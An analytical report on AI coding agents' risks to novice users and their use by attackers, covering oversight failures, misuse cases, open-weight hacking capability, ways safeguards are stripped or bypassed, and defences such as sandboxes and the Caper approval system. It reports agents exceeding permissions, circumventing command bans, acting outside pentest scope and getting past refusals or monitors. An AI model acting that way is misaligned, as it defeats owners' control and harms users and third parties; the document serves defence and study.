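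Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests may well be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but after a long run of harmless requests people may click "allow" out of habit when a harmful one arrives. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the actions that overstepped went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

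Refusing a request doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within the limits the user intended either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

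About 59% of the professionals said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Many OpenClaw users granted email access at the start, because an assistant that can't read email isn't much use to them. A novice may therefore give an agent more access than an expert would, and be less able to judge how the agent uses it.

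The study included only software practitioners, so it doesn't show how shop owners would respond to the same prompts. Some requests might be easy for them to judge. A shop owner can judge "delete all invoices from 2021" better than an engineer can, if the agent puts the request in those words and doesn't just display a command.

### Small risks over many sessions

An agent can be safe in almost every session and still be likely to cause harm eventually. If each session has a probability *p* of a harmful act, and sessions are independent, then over *n* sessions:

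*chance of at least one harmful act = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents commit one harmful act per 1,000 sessions. Someone who runs 20 sessions a week runs 1,040 in a year, and has about a 65% chance of at least one. Supervision lowers that chance by stopping some of the acts before they happen:

| Harmful acts the owner stops | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
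| None | 65% |
| Half | 41% |
| Nine in ten | 10% |

An expert who stops nine in ten of an agent's harmful actions will probably see few incidents in a year and may conclude that the agent is safe, but a novice who runs the same agent and stops fewer of those actions will probably see more incidents.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of them involving destructive actions. It rates 121 of the incidents as severe. Nobody knows how often agents misbehave, because the reports are unverified and there is no count of the sessions that went well.

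The study of 20,574 sessions found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to undo, or about one per 1,900 sessions, which is roughly half the illustrative rate. That figure could be far off, because the model that rated severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. It also comes from developers who were watching closely, and it leaves out any harm they didn't notice or mention.

Real sessions aren't independent either. Harm probably concentrates among people who use a worse model, give it broad access or leave it running alone. If a tenth of users faced one harmful act per 100 sessions and everyone else faced none, the average would still be one per 1,000 sessions. At 20 sessions a week, only about 10% of people would suffer any harm in a year, but each would suffer it about ten times. A million people would experience about 20,000 harmful acts a week, the same total as if everyone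 faced the average risk.

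## How much wide access helps attackers

Criminals and spies can rent or download the same agents as the shop owner. That could help them in three ways, and assessing each one requires a different kind of evidence.

Unskilled people might carry out attacks they couldn't before. Randomised trials could test this by giving some novices a model and others none, and police records could show whether more offenders have no background in hacking. Skilled people might attack more targets or get further into each one, which would show up in trials with experienced testers and in the number of victims per offender. Attacks might also need less human direction. Investigators could measure this by using logs to count how often a person stepped in.

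Wide access helps unskilled attackers most. A state intelligence service would probably get a capable model however tightly companies controlled it, but a teenager might not.

### Can novices carry out attacks?

Controlled studies of novices are rare. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) includes a June 2023 experiment in which people with differing hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience.

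The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the most informative trial from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

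In one study, access to AI made little clear difference to whether people could complete attacks. On the easiest attack, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained people, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening steps, where the models seemed to help them learn the basics and stay motivated.

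A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices and AI raised their success rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the result would not be statistically significant even though the true gain might be large.

Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

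This is strong evidence that the challenges no longer require a skilled person, but the researchers didn't test this with novices. They understood what they were seeing, while a novice might struggle to set up the agent or notice that it had stalled. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

A hacking contest at an American university also suggests that agents help novices more than chatbots do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who could ask an AI assistant for help. Novices often limited the assistant's usefulness by writing vague requests, leaving out important context and repeating the same question in the hope of a better answer. Agents working alone avoided this problem. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model would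 have come second in the contest, at a cost of $96. Choosing the best of 12 somewhat overstates how well agents perform, and the study had no control group without AI.

In a larger contest, NeuroGrid, 120 teams used agents and 958 didn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest, because the best teams' output rose by as much as 4.1 times. Both could be right, since the first measures the share of challenges solved and the second measures how many were solved in a given time. Teams also chose whether to use agents, so it's unclear how much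 of the difference the agents caused.

### What experienced testers gain

The evidence is clearer for people who already know how to hack. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration testing exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired them, mainly by testing experience, and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code running the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once without human direction.

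| Result | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Reached internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent helped many more people get past the outer part of the network. Once inside, people with and without the agent both averaged findings on about eight machines. Skill still mattered a lot, since the highest individual score came from someone working without AI.

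The agent alone found more flaws than the average person in either group but never gained access. A novice who can only tell the agent to continue might do no better than the agent alone, because experienced testers often got further by choosing the next target or changing the approach. But the agent's solo result comes from a single run with an inexpensive model, and stronger models can now complete some simulated attacks by themselves.

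People with the agent made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without it. Four people made most of these attempts. This is a serious problem for a lawful tester, since testing the wrong company's systems may be a crime, but an attacker has no permitted scope to exceed. Defenders therefore have to spend time controlling the agent, while attackers can use that time for the attack.

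### Recorded attacks

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another criminal was selling ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, but apparently lacked the skill to write it without AI.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, which let the model carry out actions and decide what to do next. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

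Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Operators | Apparent skill | What the model contributed | Limits and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Consistent with a state service | Automated much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations | People still directed the break-ins and refined the agents' instructions |
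| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Mixed, with some careless habits | Did nearly all the work in a theft that affected about 200 companies | One operator left their own server and credentials exposed |
| A group in China that included two undergraduates | Computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company | Searched for unknown flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month | Anthropic describes successes against only three of about 50 targets |
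| A French-speaking hacktivist, who hacked for a political cause | Unclear | Helped one person break into at least 14 of 42 targets and build a searchable database of private information | No recorded access to the other 28 |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Had already broken into hotel-booking platforms | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

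Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". I think the cases support a narrower claim, that one person or a small group can now do work that used to take a large team. Several operators had relevant training or a criminal record for similar attacks. The hacktivist comes closest to the unskilled attacker people worry about, but Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude.

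The cases are better evidence that attacks need less human direction. Some attacks ran for hours or days with little supervision, and the operators may often not have understood the systems their agents were searching. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

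Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with its own models. An amateur who gave up after an hour wouldn't appear in the report, and neither would a competent criminal running an open-weight model on their own hardware. For a month, the hacktivist used account keys stolen from other customers, so even a hosted model's user list doesn't reliably show who is using the model.

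Guru and colleagues studied a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by combining the user's skill and intent, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and those accounts had higher average risk scores.

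Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of an account's risk score (0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. This mildly supports the idea that less skilled people can now do dangerous things. But the score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether an attack worked, and better detection may explain part of the increase over the year.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the users it had banned mostly used its models to speed up familiar methods. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases also relied mainly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw.

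### How soon attackers can download the same ability

AISI tests hacking ability with short tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses are arranged so that one break-in leads to the next. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Completing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

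The Last Ones is easier than a well-defended company in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, and a route is guaranteed to exist. Nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Even modest defences would matter, because small risks compound over 32 steps. For illustration, an agent that always completed the undefended range would succeed 19% of the time if defenders had an independent 5% chance of stopping it at each step, and 3% of the time if they had a 10% chance. A bank's defenders might do much better than that, but a hair salon with nobody watching its systems is much more like the range.

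In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

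The same month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the same American models managed to run code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

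The testers had switched off safeguards that would normally block many such requests to the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows what each model could do, and it shows a wider gap than an ordinary customer would find by asking each model to attack something.

By December, the best open-weight model had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June with restricted access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

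| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version of the same network | Completed once | Came close |
| Hardest range, called Zero Energy | Not completed | Not completed |

Kimi's results show that anyone with enough computing power can now have roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic was restricting in June. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify it. The difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that Kimi is better. As with the earlier ranges, no human defenders were trying to stop Kimi.

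Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, and those cost the same, a success rate of three in ten would raise the cost per successful attack to about $140. Either amount is trivial for a criminal who expects a ransom.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out as a hosted model about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed a month later. This lag fits the range AISI measured in July, and AISI concludes that it has stayed broadly the same. OpenAI's newest models have already completed Zero Energy, so the frontier has advanced. Even if the lag stays constant, downloadable models keep getting more dangerous.

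Other estimates are similar. The lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI reported in October was for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. It comes from a different index, so it doesn't conflict with AISI's slightly shorter one. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task models can handle, measured by how long it takes a human, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two figures together show how much ability the lag represents:

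*frontier task length ÷ open-weight task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5.7 months, and the length of tasks that models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about twice as long, which gives defenders with early access a useful but fairly small advantage.

### Do better attackers mean more victims?

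None of these tests measures the number of victims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about smaller crimes, because a gradual rise in thefts from schools and shops wouldn't look like a catastrophe. GPT-5.5's public version also had safeguards, whereas users of Kimi K3.1 Pro can remove any safeguards it has.

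Even before AI, hackers shared ready-made attack programs that unskilled attackers could run without understanding them. Sperisen and colleagues think the important change is that an agent can now write such a program on request, so a novice no longer has to find one that fits the target. If suitable programs were already easy to find for most badly maintained systems, the extra harm from agents could be modest.

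Defenders also use the models. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used AI tools for penetration testing in the past year. A defender can look for flaws with full access to the code, and fixing one flaw can protect every customer at once. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will help raise the basic level of security across society, but only with new incentives and better coordination.

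A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and those who work quickly can exploit it before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

The effect on victims depends on how these changes combine:

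*successful attacks = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate*

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year and 2% succeed, for 200 successful attacks. If agents double the number of attackers and triple the attempts each one makes, while better defences halve the success rate, the total rises to 600. Defenders would have to cut the success rate to a sixth of its old level to keep the total at 200. These invented figures show how the number of victims could rise even if defences improved a great deal. Anthropic expects lower costs to make less valuable targets worth attacking. These would include many small businesses that attackers used to ignore.

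Better incident data could settle much of this question. Investigators would need to study a random sample of break-ins, not only the striking ones, and document what each offender could do before using AI. If wide access mainly helps novices, a growing share of offenders should have no earlier record or training. If it mainly helps experts, the number of offenders could stay the same while each one attacks more victims.

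Insurers could publish the number of break-ins per 1,000 insured organisations, broken down by size. This rate would be more informative than a raw count, which can rise because a new law makes more victims report. If defenders are keeping up, the rate should stay flat or fall even as open-weight models improve. A rise among small organisations alone would suggest that defences work but aren't reaching those organisations.

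Linking any increase in attacks to wide access would still be difficult. Victims can usually see what an attacker did but not which model helped, and an agent whose model runs on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with a model company. Police could learn more from the computers they seize in ordinary cases, including whether the offender used a hosted model or a downloaded one. That would also show how many attacks an account ban could have stopped.

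## Which protections still work when anyone can run an agent

A protection works only on people who can't get around it or don't want to. A shop owner who uses an agent to handle invoices has no reason to switch off a safety feature, but an attacker does. How far the attacker succeeds depends on whether a company controls their access to the model.

| Protection | Careless novice | Attacker on a hosted model | Attacker on a downloaded model |
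|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Little help, because the requests are innocent | Slow the attacker down | Easy to remove |
| Hacking material left out of training | No help | Some loss of ability | Some loss of ability |
| Provider's monitoring, identity checks and staged access | Little help | Can stop an attacker, who may go elsewhere | No effect |
| Sandbox, narrow credentials and approval in the agent tool | Strong help if on by default | No effect, since the attacker turns them off | No effect |
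| Safe defaults on the platform that hosts an app | Strong help | Fewer easy targets | Fewer easy targets |
| Law | Duties for some owners and sellers | Punishment if caught | Punishment if caught |

### What survives a download

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of it complying. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps or fewer of such training consistently undo even the techniques designed to resist it.

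Attackers may not have to disable a model's safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Developers can also publish a filter that screens requests and answers, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Sometimes attackers don't even need to disable the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

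A developer also can't take back an open-weight model that turns out badly once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and restored the old one. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. A simple program searched the training documents for listed terms, such as "pathogen". One version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

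The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a test subject, filtering it out and also actively suppressing it during training. To make a small model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

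This approach has two weaknesses for agents. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, and an agent with a search tool can look it up itself. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents. Hacking knowledge is also harder to remove than dangerous biology, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find flaws. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

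### Moonshot's attempt to leave out hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

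Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In each task, the model received a program such as the Linux kernel, along with its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released model on 81.0%.

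That is a small gain in safety. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the two figures would mean about 54% and 42% success per attempt, and an attacker could make up the difference by trying four or five times instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some of the lost tasks may stay out of reach, but extra attempts cost very little. AISI later found that the released model hacks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which implies that the removal left most of the ability intact.

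The timing of the filtering probably explains part of this. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new filter could not undo what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues got their much stronger results by filtering from the start of training. Doing that for hacking would mean training a new model from scratch, and the model might also lose some ordinary programming skill.

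Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Moonshot's comparison also leaves out the safeguards on the public versions of those closed models.

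*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which developers release a model in stages, require it to pass safety tests at each stage, and don't publish the weights at all if it fails. Some developers already stage their releases a little. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 11 days after launching it as a hosted model. A two-week delay is long enough to notice an unexpected ability but too short for a hospital to respond to it.

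### What a provider can do

A company that hosts its own model sees every request, so it can look for suspicious patterns, ban accounts, and fix a safeguard the same day someone bypasses it. It can also check who its customers are. For example, it might require penetration testers to prove that they work for a real security company before they can use the model to help write an exploit.

Staged access, as in Project Glasswing, takes this further. In April 2026, Anthropic limited that project's model, Claude Mythos Preview, to what Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* calls critical industry partners. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards passed some suspicious-looking requests to a weaker model, which answered them instead.

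Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that it was shrinking, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated company attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Epoch AI later disputed that the two models were equal, because some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The restriction therefore kept a real advantage from the general public for longer than the headlines suggested. However, a company can restrict only its own models, so a competitor can end the head start at any time by releasing a comparable one.

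These measures also burden people who have done nothing wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose a provider receives a million security questions, of which 1,000 come from attackers. If its filter catches 90% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it blocks 900 harmful requests and 9,990 lawful ones. When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops students, system administrators and people trying to secure their own websites. Loosening the filter would block fewer of these people but let more attackers through.

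Identity checks reduce wrongful refusals but favour people with an employer and paperwork. A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software may need the best model more than a bank does, but would find it harder to qualify. Staged access also leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender. The company may choose well, but it has commercial reasons to choose its own customers, and the people it excludes have nobody to appeal to.

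These protections do little for careless novices. No monitoring system would flag a request to "clean up the invoices", because the harm comes only later, if the agent deletes the wrong ones.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Owners can make an agent safer, even with the same model, by limiting what its mistakes can affect. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies of security in vibe coding and found that most of the proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Planted text that misleads the agent may also mislead a second model monitoring it.

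Agents can get around lists of forbidden commands by reaching the same functions another way. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, mention reports of agents that weren't allowed to use git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, and used a short Python script instead. Their system, Terok, treats the agent as untrustworthy. It lets the agent run any command but surrounds it with four barriers.

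- The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment that holds its project and none of the owner's other files.
- A firewall blocks every outside connection unless its address is on an approved list. For a new address, the owner gets a notification and chooses whether to allow it.
- The agent saves its work to a private copy of the project. The owner decides what to pass on to the real one.
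- A vault outside the container holds passwords and access keys. When the agent contacts a service, a program outside the container adds the real key to the request, so the agent can use the key without ever reading it.

An agent needs a key to reach its own model, and a planted instruction could make it send that key to a thief. The vault solves this problem, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with a key, so the agent can still delete data if the key allows it. The owner therefore also needs to give the agent narrow credentials, such as a key that lets it read invoices and prepare payments but not send them.

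Vyskočil and colleagues describe a design but report no tests of how well it stops attacks. They also assume that attacks can't escape the container. For an owner who can't read code, the container and the vault work without help, but the other two barriers require someone to judge whether an unfamiliar address is safe and whether the finished code is fit to pass on.

Reversible actions make such decisions less important. A mail program can keep deleted messages for 30 days, and a bank can hold a payment to a new supplier until the next day. The delay has to be longer than the owner takes to notice a mistake, so a one-day hold doesn't help an owner who checks the accounts once a month.

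### Approving an action by what it does

People are poor at approving commands one by one, and some products now use a model to do it. Claude Code's Auto Mode, for example, has a model read the conversation and each command the agent proposes. Anthropic reports that this model misses 17% of real cases in which an agent goes too far.

Some of those misses are probably unavoidable, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. A common instruction for clearing out temporary files, `make clean`, follows a recipe stored in the project. In one project it deletes files that the computer can easily regenerate. In another, it could delete the source code and its entire history. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and judges the result:

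1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command with the network switched off, and records every file the command reads or changes and every connection it attempts.
3. It reduces this record to a short report, typically under 1 kilobyte, of the changes and attempts that matter.
4. A separate model compares the report with what the user asked for.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can try another way.

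Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 ordinary programming requests that can easily lead to harm, such as a leaked password. The second has 102 tasks in which the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Each of these has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin counts as a false alarm.

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm when hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
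|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which lets the agent undo changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own agent | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between Auto Mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approving model. In one task, the user asked for a database update, and Auto Mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

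Another test shows why it helps to run the command. Without the report, the same approving model let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, the harm rate fell to 3.9%, lower than Caper's. But the system still blocked 61.8% of the twins, and a shop owner would soon switch off an approver that rejected most harmless work.

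The hidden tasks make Caper look better than it is, because the researchers designed them around the weakness it fixes. SABER, which another group made, is a better test, and Caper's improvement there was smaller. Agents also safely finished fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval system (57.4%), mostly because more tasks ended in a refusal or a question to the user. The researchers ran each task only once and didn't test Caper against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could write a tool that does nothing harmful during the trial run and causes damage later.

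Caper can undo a deleted file, but it also can't take back anything that leaves the container, such as an email or a payment. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason YoloFS did slightly worse on SABER than no approval at all. The limitation matters a great deal for the agents that untrained owners are most likely to run. An invoice agent, for example, works almost entirely through email, accounting and banking services, and Caper checks only shell commands. Those services would have to provide something similar themselves, such as a preview with a message that an owner could judge without technical knowledge, such as "this will pay £4,200 to an account you have never used".

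### Protection for people who change no settings

A novice gets whatever protection the toolmaker has turned on by default. The default sandbox in OpenAI's Codex blocks the network, which makes it hard for an agent following a planted instruction to send data out. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent reach only approved domains. But Codex's automatic reviewer, in its default setting, checks only requests to go beyond the project folder. Most of the harms in the two sets of tasks happen inside that folder and would never reach the reviewer, so the default protects the rest of the owner's computer much better than the project.

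Terok and Caper protect only people who have heard of them and can install them. The owners who need them most are the least likely to do either. The automatic separation of databases that Replit announced after its accident is better protection, because it covers customers who don't know they need it.

Platforms that host finished apps could do the same for the flaws auditors found in agent-built apps. A platform can make every new database table private until the owner opens it, and refuse to publish an app until an automatic test has logged in as one customer and failed to fetch another's records. It can also keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work, which would have saved PocketOS's data. A platform that competes on ease of use has some reason to avoid these defaults, since an app that shows nobody any data looks broken. An owner can also ask the agent to make a private table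 public, so the platform should explain in plain words what that would expose.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of the new legal duties fall on people who sell software or train the largest models, and several haven't started yet.

| Rule | Who has duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU or puts their own into service | People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 at the earliest |
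| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of commercial software products | Since 11 September, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The main security duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January |
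| US agent standards | Nobody, since they are voluntary | NIST is still developing them |
| China's draft export controls | Exporters of certain AI hacking tools | Proposed in October |

If the salon owner builds an agent that answers customers in the EU, the agent has to make clear that it is an AI. A booking page is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products such as installable programs and generally excludes ordinary websites. The GDPR, Europe's older data protection law, matters more to the salon because it requires businesses to keep their customers' data reasonably secure, even if the owners can't read their own code.

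A small firm that sells an installable agent has more obligations. It already has to report exploited flaws, giving a first warning within 24 hours, and from December 2027 it will have to ship the product with secure default settings. Once in force, the secure-defaults requirement could protect novices better than any warning label, but it won't apply to someone who shares free software non-commercially.

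The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation if they show that a defect caused the damage, without having to prove that the maker was careless. If a defective agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, but a shop that lost its invoices would not, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A leak of customers' details doesn't count as damage by itself either, so the directive doesn't cover two of the most common ways an agent can harm a small business or its customers.

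California's law applies to a few AI companies and hardly affects anyone who builds an agent on a rented model. China's draft rule would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If publishing a model's weights counts as exporting them, the rule could affect the companies that make the strongest open-weight models. It could also hinder defenders, who use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do.

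### What can be ready in four to seven months

Strengthening the targets is the only measure that offers much protection against an attacker with a downloaded model. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders four to seven months to do this. In that time they have to notice what a new model can do, write the fix, and get people to install it. If noticing takes a month and writing the fix takes two, a five-month lag leaves two months for installation.

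Whether two months is enough depends mostly on whether installation is automatic. If a constant share of the remaining users installs the fix each month, then:

*share still exposed = (1 − monthly share who install it)^months*

Suppose that each month, 80% of the users who still lack the fix get it if updates are automatic, and 15% do if they have to install it themselves. After two months, 4% of the first group and 72% of the second are still exposed. After the full seven months, 32% of the second group are still exposed. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an extra month or two of restricted access helps a browser maker much more than it helps the owner of an old accounting server.

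| Can be ready within the window | Usually takes longer |
|---|---|
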